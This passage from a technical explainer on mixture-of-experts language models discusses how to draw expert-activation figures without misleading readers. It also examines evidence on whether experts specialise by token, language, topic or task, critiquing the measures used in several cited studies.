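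Falke and colleagues trained models with 98 different balancing set-ups. The models that combined high purity with high utilisation tended to predict text best, which suggests that the two metrics measure something that matters for performance. They ran the main experiments on models with 270 million parameters and confirmed their conclusions in a model with 9.6 billion. The reference applies only to this mixture of languages. Legal and medical English share most of their vocabulary, and a model like OLMoE has no equivalent router for judging how pure its experts should be.

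## How can activation patterns be drawn without misleading the reader?

Measuring how often each OLMoE expert activates in each of six domains gives 6,144 numbers. Few people would read a table that long, so researchers plot the data. Every plot leaves some of the data out, and choices that seem cosmetic, such as the range of a colour scale or the order of the bars, can make experts look far more specialised than they are.

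### Heat maps

The most familiar display is a heat map with one row per layer and one column per expert. Each cell's colour shows how often that expert activates on one kind of text. A reader can see at a glance which experts activate often and which layers use only a few of them.

When a chart has a row for each layer and a column for each expert number, the columns are misleading because each layer numbers its experts separately. A dark streak down column 5 looks like one busy expert but consists of several unrelated ones. Sorting each row from the busiest expert to the least busy, and labelling the horizontal axis "rank", removes these false streaks. Another option is to draw each layer separately, with a row for each domain, so that each column represents one expert.

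Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this second layout in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*. They test a training penalty that encourages the router to treat domains differently, and their heat maps compare English, Chinese and mathematical text. The main figure shows three of the model's 16 layers, which they call representative, and the appendix shows all 16. The three are among the layers where scrambling the router's choices did the most damage to the model's predictions, so a typical layer may well show weaker patterns.

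Plotting software usually stretches the colours between the smallest and largest values in each panel, so a layer whose frequencies run from 12% to 13% looks as uneven as one whose frequencies run from 0% to 60%. Using the same scale for every panel prevents this, but a single expert that is active for 90% of tokens can then make differences among the others hard to see. On a scale from 0% to 90%, the difference between 10% and 15% takes up only an eighteenth of the range. It helps to cap the scale at, say, 40%, mark the cells that exceed it, and show the uniform baseline on the colour key.

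### Bars and sorting

Lengths are easier to compare than colours, so bars work well for a single layer. *MoE Lens* draws one bar for each of DeepSeekMoE's 64 routed experts and adds a dashed line at the uniform baseline, 6/64 or about 9.4%. Separate panels show English text, French questions and school mathematics problems. Placing the three bars for each expert side by side would show which experts are above the line in every domain, and so are used often in general rather than specialised for one domain.

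Sorting the bars by height can make sampling noise look like a pattern. Suppose each of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer has a true frequency of 12.5%, and the sample has 200 independent tokens. The sorted bars would still slope smoothly from about 18% to about 7%, which looks like a hierarchy of experts.

Sorting the experts misleads more when a figure compares two domains. If they are sorted by their activity on law, the code panel looks ragged next to the law panel, and the experts most active on law tend to be less active on code. Part of that drop is due to chance, because sorting puts experts with accidentally high law counts first. Sorting the experts using half of the documents and plotting their activity on the other half avoids this bias.

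A bar also hides differences between documents. In the invented legal sample from the previous section, an expert could be active for 30% of tokens because it handled 30% of the tokens in every document, or because it handled 60% of those in each patent and none elsewhere. The bar would look the same in both cases. Adding a small dot for each document distinguishes them, because the dots would either all sit at 30% or be split evenly between 60% and zero.

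Pooling tokens from documents of unequal length gives long documents more influence. If a sample contains 19 contracts of 100 tokens and one judgment of 8,100, the judgment supplies 81% of the tokens. Averaging per-document frequencies instead gives the judgment a weight of 5%. Either choice can be reasonable. *Expert Calibration Lens for Pruning Mixture of Experts* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares how a model uses its experts on two datasets, and it deliberately weights by tokens after excluding padding. The caption should state which method a figure uses.

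### Difference maps

Researchers can show how activation changes between two conditions by subtracting one heat map from the other. The difference map needs a diverging colour scale, with white at zero and equally strong colours for equal gains and losses. In the law and code example, expert 2 would stand out at +12 points and expert 8 at −10, while expert 1, which is used heavily and about equally for both, would almost disappear. Gains and losses cancel out within each layer, so one expert's loss may only reflect another's gain.

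Showing changes in activation frequency as ratios instead of differences makes rare experts stand out more and busy ones less. An expert that rises from 30% to 42% gains 12 percentage points, but its new frequency is only 1.4 times the old one. An expert that rises from 1% to 3% gains only two points, but its frequency triples. With 200 tokens in each sample, that is an increase from two activations to six.

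Raman and colleagues' specialization score, a logarithm of such a ratio, would need care if shown as colour. Its maximum is about +2.6, but an expert with an average activation rate of 12.5% across the domains scores about −10.3 in a domain where it is never active. That value depends almost entirely on the constant 0.0001, which the formula adds to both rates to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On a symmetrical colour scale wide enough to include −10.3, even the strongest preferences would look pale.

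A difference map also doesn't show which differences are reliable unless the designer greys out the cells whose interval includes zero. According to Raman and colleagues, S. Sapiru's MoE-Visualization-GPT20B tracks how routing choices in a single model shift between variations of a prompt.

### What each expert receives

The displays so far show which experts process a given domain. A composition chart instead shows which domains each expert's tokens come from. Each expert gets one bar, divided into the shares of its tokens from each domain.

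For three domains, a triangle plot can show all of a layer's experts at once. Each corner stands for a domain, and an expert's position is the average of the corners, weighted by the share of its tokens that comes from each domain. With English at (0, 0), Chinese at (1, 0) and mathematics at (0.5, 0.87), an expert whose tokens are half English, a quarter Chinese and a quarter mathematical lies at (0.375, 0.22). An expert that receives only Chinese tokens lies at the Chinese corner, and one with equal shares lies in the centre.

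Li and colleagues use this plot for the English, Chinese and mathematical text. The experts cluster around the centre after ordinary training, but many lie near the corners after training with the penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that the experts have become functionally specialised. However, the plot shows only which kind of text each expert's tokens came from, so it is evidence of routing specialisation, which the penalty rewards.

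These shares, when calculated from token counts, depend on the mixture of text in the sample, so adding mathematical text would pull every point towards the mathematics corner. A cross marking the sample's mixture gives readers the right reference point. Dividing each expert's activation frequencies by their sum, instead of using token counts, moves the cross to the centre.

Rarely used experts can also end up in the corners by chance. An expert with no preference that receives only four tokens has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all of them from the same domain. Sizing each dot in proportion to the expert's token count shows which corner positions are based on almost no data. Four domains would need a tetrahedron instead of a triangle, so the divided bars are more practical for more than three domains.

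### Co-activation matrices

A co-activation matrix shows, for every pair of experts in a layer, how often the column's expert is active on tokens that activate the row's expert. A bright cell off the diagonal suggests that the two experts work together.

In a heatmap of how often experts are active together, popular experts produce bright columns even when they have no special link to any other expert. Suppose expert A is active for 40% of tokens, expert B for 10%, and both together for 8%. B is active for 20% of A's tokens, but A is active for 80% of B's. Dividing each cell by the column expert's overall frequency gives 2 in both cases, meaning the pair occurs twice as often as it would if the two were independent. The neutral value is slightly below 1 because each token activates a fixed number of experts, so selecting one leaves fewer places for the others. In OLMoE, it is about 0.89 if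 all experts are equally popular.

Some figures labelled "co-activation" show transitions from one expert to the next. *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) studies a design in which each token passes through the same layer's experts several times, and its heat maps plot the expert used in one pass against the expert used in the next. Because both axes list the same experts, a bright diagonal would mean that tokens return to the expert they have just left. The diagonal has no such meaning in a matrix of transitions between two different layers, where the axes list different experts.

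### Coloured tokens

Colouring the tokens of a text by expert shows routing in context. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025), a software package for assembling sparse models from existing dense ones, includes a viewer that does this. The viewer averages each expert's routing weight over all layers and colours each token for the expert with the highest average. A second panel lists the averages.

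Averaging over layers makes sense when each expert's networks all come from a single source model. In one example, one expert consists of the feed-forward networks of a model trained on Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script, another comes from a model trained on the same dialect in Latin letters, and the last comes from the original model, so "Expert 2" has the same origin in every layer. In OLMoE, the same average would combine 16 unrelated networks.

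A single colour also hides how close the weights were, since 0.51 and 0.49 look the same as 0.99 and 0.01. Chamma and colleagues describe the colour in one place as showing the expert with the most votes across layers and in another as showing the expert with the highest average weight. These two rules can pick different experts. Suppose that, in a five-layer model, expert A wins three layers by 0.55 to 0.45 and expert B wins the other two by 0.90 to 0.10. A has more votes, but B has the higher average weight, 0.63 to 0.37.

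With 64 experts there are too many colours to tell apart. A figure can instead highlight the tokens routed to a single expert in a single layer, or group tokens by their whole routing pattern and show the groups. The Allen Institute for AI's *EMO* (2026), a sparse model trained so that all tokens in a document choose from a shared pool of experts, comes with a viewer that shows clusters of tokens with similar router activations. The viewer covers the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, for both EMO and an ordinary sparse model trained on the same data.

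In Ai2's example of a health article, EMO would put almost all the article's tokens in a cluster called "Health, Medical & Wellness", while in the ordinary model the article's largest cluster would be "Possessives & Definite Articles". The contrast is clear, but the display depends on the researchers' choice of 32 clusters and on cluster names that a language model wrote. It also covers only the beginnings of documents, which have more titles and introductions than other parts.

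### Flat maps of many dimensions

The algorithms UMAP and t-SNE turn points with many coordinates into a flat map on which similar points lie close together. In the UMAP view of *MoEXViz*, each point is one expert in one layer, and its six original coordinates are its activation frequencies in the six domains. Experts from different layers can share a map because these coordinates refer to domains, not to expert numbers.

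The map uses cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions of the coordinates, not their size. An expert that is active for 40% of tokens in every domain therefore counts as identical to one active for 1% in every domain. The colour of each point shows the domain in which the expert is most active, even if the difference is tiny. An expert that is active for 12.6% of code tokens and 12.5% of tokens in every other domain gets the colour for code, so a layer without any specialists would still appear in six colours. Colouring only the experts with a reliable preference and leaving the others grey would prevent this.

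The gaps between groups on such maps are hard to interpret because both algorithms mainly preserve which points are neighbours. t-SNE also evens out differences in density, which matters for *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026). The paper uses t-SNE on three models that process both images and text, and on its maps image patches form tight clusters by domain, while text tokens are more diffuse. One can check this clustering without the map by counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the original coordinates share its domain. It would be best to exclude neighbours from the same image or document, since they are likely to be similar whatever the domain.

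### Routing-path diagrams

A routing-path diagram has a column for each layer and a point for each expert, and a line connects the experts that process a token in successive layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) draws the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Three separate panels show colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or explanation, and colons in times of day.

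If the experts stand in numerical order, the lines become tangled even when the routing is consistent. A group of tokens might all go from expert 3 to expert 120 and then to expert 14, so their lines zigzag across the page. A few such groups are enough to make the diagram unreadable. Ye and colleagues believe this is a key reason why researchers have paid little attention to paths across many layers.

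The order of the experts within a column is arbitrary, so the designer can change it. Ye and colleagues choose the order with a method that Kozo Sugiyama and colleagues published in 1981 for drawing layered networks with few line crossings.

1. Pool the tokens from all groups and count how many go from each expert to each expert in the next layer.
2. Place the experts in each layer in order of how often the router selects them.
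3. Go through the layers from first to last, moving each expert to the average height of the experts that send it tokens, weighted by the number of tokens.
4. Go back from last to first, using the experts in the following layer instead.
5. Keep the final positions for every panel.

Three experts at heights 1, 2 and 3 might send all their tokens to experts 3, 1 and 2 of the next layer, respectively. If the receiving experts are drawn in numerical order, the lines cross twice. Ordering them by the average height of their senders, weighted by token count, gives 3, 1, 2 and removes both crossings. The weights matter when an expert has several senders. If it receives six tokens from height 1 and two from height 3, its new height is (6 × 1 + 2 × 3)/8 = 1.5.

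Panels need to share a fixed layout to be comparable. If each panel had its own, the same expert could appear at the top of one and the bottom of another, and identical routing might look different. Each panel would also look as tidy as the method could make it. When the layout is computed from the pooled data, lines in different positions mean that the tokens went to different experts. The groups should be similar in size, because a much larger one would determine the layout. Ye and colleagues balanced their groups by having other language models write the texts, though generated texts may be more alike than natural ones and so produce tighter bundles.

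The diagram still omits most of the routing, because it shows only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which is 48 of the 384 selections that Qwen3-30B-A3B makes for a token. Versions that merge paths into thick lines between neighbouring layers lose more information. If ten tokens go from expert A through B to C and ten others go from D through B to E, the merged lines look the same as if the first ten had gone to E and the others to C. A good control is to assign the tokens to the panels at random, which should make all the panels look alike.

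### MoEXViz

Raman and colleagues built MoEXViz partly so that users could check a statistic against the tokens it was computed from. It handles OLMoE, JetMoE-8B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. A PyTorch program runs a model on a fixed set of prompts, logs the routers' outputs and saves the results as JSON, a text format that browsers can read. The browser then draws the saved values, so the user needs neither the model nor a graphics processor.

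The raw logs take up gigabytes, so the program has to shrink them. It stores weight matrices only for routed experts that at least one token activated, along with any shared experts. It also averages blocks of neighbouring entries in large matrices, so each cell in those displays shows the mean of a block rather than an individual weight.

One part of the tool follows single tokens. The user picks one of 12 prompts and steps through the layers, seeing which experts the router selects, their weights, the weighted sum of their outputs and, at the end, the model's prediction. For JetMoE-8B, which also has experts in its attention step, the tool shows the two routers separately. The other part compares domains, using five prompts each for code, mathematics, biomedicine, law, creative writing and conversation. Besides the UMAP view, it has activation grids, trends across layers and lists of the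 most active experts.

In the histogram view, each bar shows an expert's activation frequency in one domain and layer. Clicking on a bar opens a panel with that frequency, the frequency divided by *k*, the average softmax probability and the specialization score. Below these, the panel lists up to 40 tokens that went to the expert and gives the number left out. The list can quickly expose a bad label, for instance if the tokens of a supposed legal expert are mostly commas. However, it contains the tokens with the highest routing scores, so it isn't the representative sample that Raman and colleagues call it. For an expert with 1,000 tokens, it would show only the 4% that the router matched to it most strongly. A random sample would be more representative.

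The trend view has a similar bias. For each domain and layer, it averages the frequencies of the *k* busiest experts. In a sample of 200 independent tokens, an OLMoE layer that uses all its experts equally would score about 16% instead of 12.5%, because the average includes only the experts whose counts happen to be highest.

### Biomedical and legal prompts

The domain grids in MoEXViz are correct but can suggest the wrong conclusion. For OLMoE's last layer, each domain has an 8 × 8 grid of experts, with the eight most used outlined. The biomedical and legal grids share only two outlined cells, so the domains appear to use largely separate experts. The table compares the counts that Raman and colleagues report for the three models with random sets of the same size.

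| Model | Top experts that differ | Average for two random sets | Chance that random sets overlap at least as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 of 8 | 7.0 | 26% |
| JetMoE-8B | 1 of 2 | 1.5 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2 of 6 | 5.4 | 0.03% |

In all three models, the two domains share more experts than random sets do on average, but only DeepSeek-MoE-16B's excess is too large to be chance. A few experts that are active on every kind of text could explain even that excess. Comparing the other 14 pairs of domains would settle this, because the same four experts would keep appearing in the overlap if that explanation were right.

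Five prompts per domain may also be too few to identify the top experts reliably. If each prompt had 20 tokens, a frequency of 12.5% would have a standard error of at least 3.3 points, which may well exceed the gap between the eighth and ninth busiest experts. Chance would then largely determine which of the two is outlined. Two sets of biomedical prompts would also differ in some of their top experts, and in a layer that used all its experts equally, they would differ in about seven of eight. The count for biomedicine against law therefore means little without the same count for two sets of prompts from one domain.

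A scatter plot would show the data better. Each expert is a dot, with its activation frequency on biomedical text on one axis and on legal text on the other. Experts that activate equally often in both domains lie on the diagonal, with the most frequently activated ones farthest along it. Experts that activate more often in one domain lie to one side. The plot needs no cut-off to choose which experts to highlight, and each dot can have an uncertainty interval.

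### Experts that look dormant

Blank cells in a heat map are easy to misread as unused experts. Martin Alderson built a viewer that animates a model's routing token by token, with a second panel that accumulates the selections into a heat map. On any given short prompt, about 25% of the experts never activated, but it was a different 25% each time. (Alderson made the viewer as a weekend project and warns that it may contain serious mistakes.)

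Short prompts leave blanks in a plot even if no expert is dormant. An expert with activation frequency *f* stays idle through *T* independent tokens with probability (1 − *f*)ᵀ. If Qwen3-30B-A3B used all its experts equally, about 28% of them would be idle during a 20-token text, but only 0.2% during a 100-token text. Real routing is uneven and neighbouring tokens often share experts, so blanks persist in longer texts than these figures suggest. An expert that is active for 1% of tokens has a 37% chance of staying idle through 100 independent tokens. As a rule of thumb, no activations in *T* independent tokens is compatible with a frequency of up to about 3/*T*, so you cannot rule out a frequency of 1% even after 300 tokens without an activation.

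Plotting the result against the sample size shows whether a sample is large enough. Salim and colleagues do this for the experts that gpt-oss-20b uses most, ranked by average router probability. The set stops changing after roughly 32 to 64 text sequences, but the most-used experts are the easiest to identify, and rarely used ones can require much more text. Two sets can also overlap heavily by chance. In one test, the researchers keep 24 of the 32 experts in each layer, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6.

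### A recipe for an honest figure

1. Draw one layer per panel, or sort the experts within each layer and label the axis "rank".
2. Use the same scale in every panel and mark the uniform baseline on it.
3. Choose the order of the experts, or the layout of the paths, from documents that the figure does not show, and keep it fixed.
4. Show each document as a dot, or add intervals from resampling whole documents.
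5. Include a control panel that compares two halves of the same domain.
6. State the model, the layers and the reason for choosing them, the numbers of documents and tokens, and whether the values are counts or weights.
7. Publish the underlying counts, with a random sample of tokens for every expert that the figure labels.

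## Which topics, languages and kinds of word do experts respond to?

Counts on labelled text show that routers respond strongly to particular words and punctuation marks, and in some models to languages. They usually respond less strongly to topics. Studies disagree about how much less, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers choose different labels and measures. All of this evidence concerns routing specialisation, meaning which tokens an expert receives.

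### Words and punctuation

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes an early attempt to find out what experts specialise in. The model has an encoder, which reads a text with gaps in it, and a decoder, which writes the missing words. Each half has six sparse layers of 32 experts. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and checked by hand which experts received which tokens. Some encoder experts received mostly punctuation, and others mostly verbs, proper names, numbers or articles. At every layer, at least one expert specialised in the tokens that mark the gaps. The researchers say they picked these examples from among many experts that showed no clear pattern, so the examples show that specialised experts exist, but not that they are typical.

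The decoder spread the gap markers much more evenly over its experts than the encoder did. The entropy of their routing was 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder, equivalent to an even spread over three to nine experts, and 3.4 in the decoder, equivalent to an even spread over 30 of the 32.

A multilingual version of the model had an encoder expert that received both "for" and the French "pour", but the researchers found no expert that specialised in one language. They attribute this to load balancing during training, which balanced the use of experts within small groups of usually two to four sequences, each in a single language. If a group contains only French and Japanese, balancing it forces all 32 experts to accept French or Japanese tokens.

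In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) examined whether experts specialise in subjects such as biology and philosophy. They counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers of Mixtral-8x7B on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and scientific archives. They were surprised to find no obvious patterns by topic. The distributions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly, which they attribute to its artificial and repetitive language. The routing followed syntax to some extent. For example, the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

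They also measured how often two consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert. Random routing would give 12.5%. The first layer came close to that, at 14% to 15%, but the middle layer reached 24% to 28%. Routing in the middle layer therefore seems to depend on something that neighbouring tokens share. It could be a property of the passage that the Pile's labels don't capture.

*OpenMoE* (2024) compared how one model with 32 experts per layer routed different kinds of text. Across the parts of a large training collection, most experts showed no preference, although expert 21 slightly favoured code and expert 10 slightly favoured books. Routing also differed little between four programming languages, but it differed more between human languages. On translations of the same talks, simplified and traditional Chinese both favoured experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean both favoured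 expert 14.

The strongest pattern by far was that individual tokens tended to go to the same few experts regardless of context, which the paper calls context-independent specialisation. For example, the fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". Related words also tended to share an expert. The top tokens for expert 31 included "can", "will" and "would", and those for expert 30 included "have", "has" and "had".

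The same lists show why expert 21 seemed to specialise in code. The tokens it responds to most include the equals sign and the line break, which are common in code and mathematics. Suppose an expert is active for 90% of these symbols and 10% of all other tokens, whatever the text is about. If the symbols make up 20% of code and 3% of prose, the expert will be active for 26% of code tokens and 12% of prose tokens, so a chart by domain would make it look like a code specialist.

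### Differences by domain

Muennighoff and colleagues reached a different conclusion about OLMoE. Many of its experts were active far more or less often than the 12.5% baseline on particular sources of text. The most extreme was the first expert in the lowest layer, which was active for nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. Experts were used much more evenly on a broad sample of web pages. When Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same measure to Mixtral, its experts stayed close to their 25% baseline in every domain and layer they plotted.

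However, an expert that activates often in one domain isn't necessarily a specialist in it. *XPERT* (2026) plots how often OLMoE's experts activate on GitHub code, arXiv papers and a collection of instructions for chat models. It lists expert 0 of the lowest layer among the experts that are highly active on all three. If the two papers number the experts in the same way, this is the expert that looked almost perfectly specialised for arXiv.

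For each token in OLMoE's vocabulary, Muennighoff and colleagues also computed how often a given expert was the router's top choice. The table shows some of the results for layer 7.

| Expert | Words, with the share of their appearances for which this expert was the top choice |
|---|---|
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), husband (70%) |
| 4 | sq (89%), PCR (46%), median (41%) |
| 7 | Jesus (98%), Holy (80%), Spirit (66%) |
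| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) |
| 37 | Sunday (100%), Olympic (100%), Christmas (100%) |
| 43 | Armenian (100%), Iraq (95%), Singapore (88%) |

Several of these groups are based on meaning, so the router responds to more than punctuation and word endings. The lists also explain some of the domain differences. Expert 4 favours measurement terms, which are common in scientific papers and probably in code that does calculations, but rare in books. Expert 3 favours words for relatives and is one of the three most active experts in layer 7 on books.

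This evidence doesn't establish that expert 7 is a "religion expert". The percentages are shares of each word's appearances, not shares of the expert's tokens. The average OLMoE expert is the top choice for one token in 64. If "Jesus" makes up one token in 10,000, and expert 7 is the top choice for every "Jesus" and for an average number of tokens overall, the word accounts for only about 0.6% of the expert's top-choice tokens. The table doesn't show what the other tokens are.

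Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral looks so different from OLMoE because its developers "upcycled" it, meaning that they made its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a finished dense model, Mistral. Experts that start out identical may never diverge much. *OpenMoE* gives the same explanation for finding context-independent routing in DeepSeek-MoE, which was trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. The number of experts may matter too. Mixtral selects two of its eight experts for each token, so the average expert has to process a quarter of all text and can't be very selective.

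The choice of measure can reverse the comparison, though. *What Gets Activated* (2026) uses a score based on both the router's choices and its certainty, and by that score Mixtral's experts are more specialised by domain than those of the other models it tests. Across the models, it finds that only a minority of experts are strongly specialised by domain and most are hardly specialised at all.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also reports that expert use differs by domain. The differences were larger in models whose training balanced expert use with adjustable biases than in those whose training balanced it with a penalty, so the strength of the domain pattern depends partly on the balancing method.

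### A test on ten models

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* answers its own question with yes. It covers ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters and between 16 and 512 experts per layer. After separating domain-specific tokens from common ones by their estimated effect on the model's loss, the paper scores each expert *e* for domain *D*:

g(*e*) = (activation frequency of *e* on *D*) × (share of its tokens that are domain-specific − share that are common)

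The formula is meant to reward experts that are used often and mainly for domain-specific tokens, but it can rank an expert that favors those tokens below one that has no preference. Suppose 15% of tokens are domain-specific. An expert active for 40% of tokens, 30% of them domain-specific, receives twice as many domain-specific tokens as chance would give it, yet its score is 0.40 × (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.16. An expert active for 2% of tokens, with no preference, scores higher at 0.02 × (0.15 − 0.85) = −0.014. The score makes sense only for experts whose tokens are mostly domain-specific.

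More importantly, the score doesn't compare domains, so an expert that handles the important words in every exam question would score well for mathematics, biology and law.

The paper therefore relies on a second step to show that the experts are specialised. For each model, the researchers tripled the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert and tested the model on 10% of the mathematics questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark (about 135). Accuracy rose in all ten models, by between 3% and 45%. An improvement in every model is striking, but the paper reports no comparison with a randomly chosen expert, and a 3% gain on 135 questions is only a few questions.

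Results from the same paper suggest that some of the gains have little to do with subject knowledge. The researchers also tested RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts associated with a model's "thinking" instead of a subject. In the larger gpt-oss model, RICE raised accuracy in biology from 72.8% to 85.8%, and boosting the biology experts raised it to 88.1%, so most of the improvement did not require targeting biology. In gpt-oss-20b the choice of experts seems to matter more, because RICE lowered accuracy in biology from 76.4% to 73.1% while boosting 20 biology experts raised it to 78.7%. But boosting only the top five or ten lowered it to about 73%. Multiplying the weights of the top 20 by 0.1 should weaken them, and so reduce accuracy if they held the model's knowledge of biology, but accuracy rose slightly to 77.0%.

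*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) addresses the same question better because it compares domains. It identifies neurons within the experts that it classes as exclusive to one domain. It then divides a domain's share of the exclusive neurons in one expert by its share of all exclusive neurons. A ratio above 1 means that the expert contains more neurons for that domain than expected. No expert can exceed 1 for every domain, so heavy use alone can't explain a high ratio. The paper found experts with ratios above 1 for every domain in every layer it tested. On new text, experts with a higher ratio for a domain also tended to receive relatively more of its tokens. The median rank correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly. Routing is therefore related to domain, but many experts depart from this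 pattern.

### Languages

Languages produce some of the clearest patterns. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reading test that exists in many languages. The content is nearly the same in each language, so differences in routing should reflect language rather than topic.

Activation frequencies were compared for each pair of languages using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts used similar experts. Russian resembled Ukrainian, for example, and Japanese resembled both forms of written Chinese. The similarity was highest in the middle layers and fell towards both ends of the network.

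To find experts that serve a single language, Chen and colleagues took the most frequently selected experts for each of ten languages. They divided each expert's activation frequency in one language by the sum of its frequencies in all ten, and called the expert exclusive to that language if the result exceeded a threshold. The early and late layers had more of these experts than the middle layers. Chen and colleagues infer that the early layers process the particular input language, the middle layers work in largely the same way for all languages, and the late layers produce the particular output language. Masking the exclusive experts also had its main effects in the early and late layers.

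English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the largest number of exclusive experts. The model also used exclusive experts heavily for Swahili and Bengali, which have little training data. Languages with a moderate amount of data, such as French and Korean, had remarkably few, although the model performs well in them. Chen and colleagues suggest that these languages benefit from sharing experts with English and Chinese.

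The choice of languages may explain part of this. Suppose an expert is active for 30% of Spanish tokens, 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other eight languages. Spanish accounts for 44% of the sum of these rates, so the expert isn't exclusive to Spanish at a threshold of 50%. If the researchers had left French out, the figure would be 79% and the expert would count as exclusive. The ten languages include several related European languages but no close relative of Swahili. Korean and Arabic have no close relatives in the set either, so the choice of languages can't be the whole explanation.

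These results seem to contradict *ST-MoE*, which found no specialisation by language, but the difference may come from how the models were trained. Qwen3's developers balanced the load across its experts over much larger batches of text than the groups of two to four sequences in *ST-MoE*. A large batch contains many languages, so an expert can concentrate on one of them while the overall load stays balanced.

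### Identifying the task from the whole pattern

The studies above mostly examine what individual experts respond to. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) tested how much all the experts together reveal about a text, using a chat version of OLMoE and 80 prompts. There were 20 prompts of each of four kinds: requests for code, mathematics problems, requests for stories and factual questions. The model wrote 32 tokens in reply to each prompt.

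For every prompt, Avinash counted how often each expert was active and divided by the total for its layer. With 64 experts in each of 16 layers, this gives a list of 1,024 numbers, which the paper calls a routing signature. The average cosine similarity between two signatures was 0.84 when their prompts came from the same category and 0.62 when they came from different ones. The gap was 1.44 times the typical spread of these similarities. It was smallest in the early layers and largest around layer 13.

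Avinash then trained a linear classifier to recognise the category from the signature alone. It correctly classified 92.5% of prompts held out from training, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Avinash also simulated random routing with the same number of activations in each layer. The similarity under simulated routing fell between the two real averages, so load balancing alone can't explain the result.

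The 92.5% accuracy comes from only 80 prompts, of which 74 were classified correctly, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 97%. Avinash wrote or collected the prompts, and those within a category may share phrases such as "write a function" or "tell a story", so a classifier that saw only the words might do equally well. The paper doesn't include that comparison. Avinash tested one model on one set of prompts, did not intervene on any expert, and explicitly does not claim that individual experts correspond to skills people would recognise.

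Now compare this with a check by Lasy and colleagues, who repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through the model. For each expert and each part, they computed

preference = (share of the expert's tokens that come from this part) / (this part's share of all tokens)

A preference of 1 means that the expert receives text from a source in proportion to that source's share of all the text. It also equals the expert's activation frequency on the source divided by its overall frequency, so an expert with an overall frequency of 12.5% could reach at most 8. Preferences cluster tightly around 1 in all three layers that the paper plots. If experts specialised in these sources, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. A few experts do have strong peaks, for example on GitHub or arXiv. Lasy and colleagues take the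 clustering as evidence against experts that each cover one broad domain, in line with their main argument that an expert serves many unrelated features.

### Many weak preferences

In one model the routing record is enough to identify the task almost every time, while in the other hardly any expert prefers one source of text. The models and texts differ, but both results could be true even in a single model, because many slight preferences can add up to a clear signal.

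An expert's activation frequency varies from prompt to prompt, even within one task. Suppose its average differs between tasks A and B by only 0.3 standard deviations of this variation. Someone who guesses the task from this expert's frequency on a single prompt will be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

We can add up the evidence from all 64 experts, counting low use as evidence for A if the expert leans towards B. The differences add up to 64 × 0.3 = 19.2. The random variation grows more slowly, because some experts are above their average when others are below. If the experts vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is √64 = 8. The tasks are then 19.2 / 8 = 2.4 standard deviations apart, and guesses are right 88% of the time. In general, if *n* independent experts each separate the tasks by *d* standard deviations, together they separate them by *d*√*n*.

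Real experts aren't independent, since a long quotation or an unusual format can shift many of them at once. The last column of the table gives the results for a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of experts, after reversing the sign of those that lean towards B.

| Experts used | Separation if independent | Correct guesses if independent | Correct guesses with correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
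| 1 | 0.3 | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 62% | 60% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 73% | 65% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 88% | 67% |
| 256 | 4.8 | 99% | 68% |

Even a small correlation of this kind limits how much extra experts help. A classifier as accurate as Avinash's therefore needs preferences that are stronger than 0.3 standard deviations, nearly independent, or both.

To see how such slight preferences would look in the analysis by Lasy and colleagues, suppose each prompt has 50 independent tokens and the expert is active for 12.5% of tokens on average. Its frequency then varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is 1.4 points. The expert would be active for about 13.2% of tokens in task A and 11.8% in task B. With equal amounts of text from both, its preferences would be 1.06 and 0.94. On a plot of all the experts, these values would fall in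 the cluster around 1.

This shows only that the findings are compatible. A few strongly specialised experts could also let a classifier recognise the task. Removing the most informative experts from the signature and retraining the classifier could distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy barely changed, the information would have to be spread over many experts. Avinash doesn't report such a test.

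### How labels limit the findings

Studies of this kind can only find differences between the categories they label. The Pile, for example, is divided by source rather than by subject. Its GitHub portion contains instructions in plain English as well as code, and its arXiv portion covers many sciences but is nearly all in LaTeX. An expert that is unusually active on arXiv may therefore be responding to physics, formal prose or LaTeX markup.

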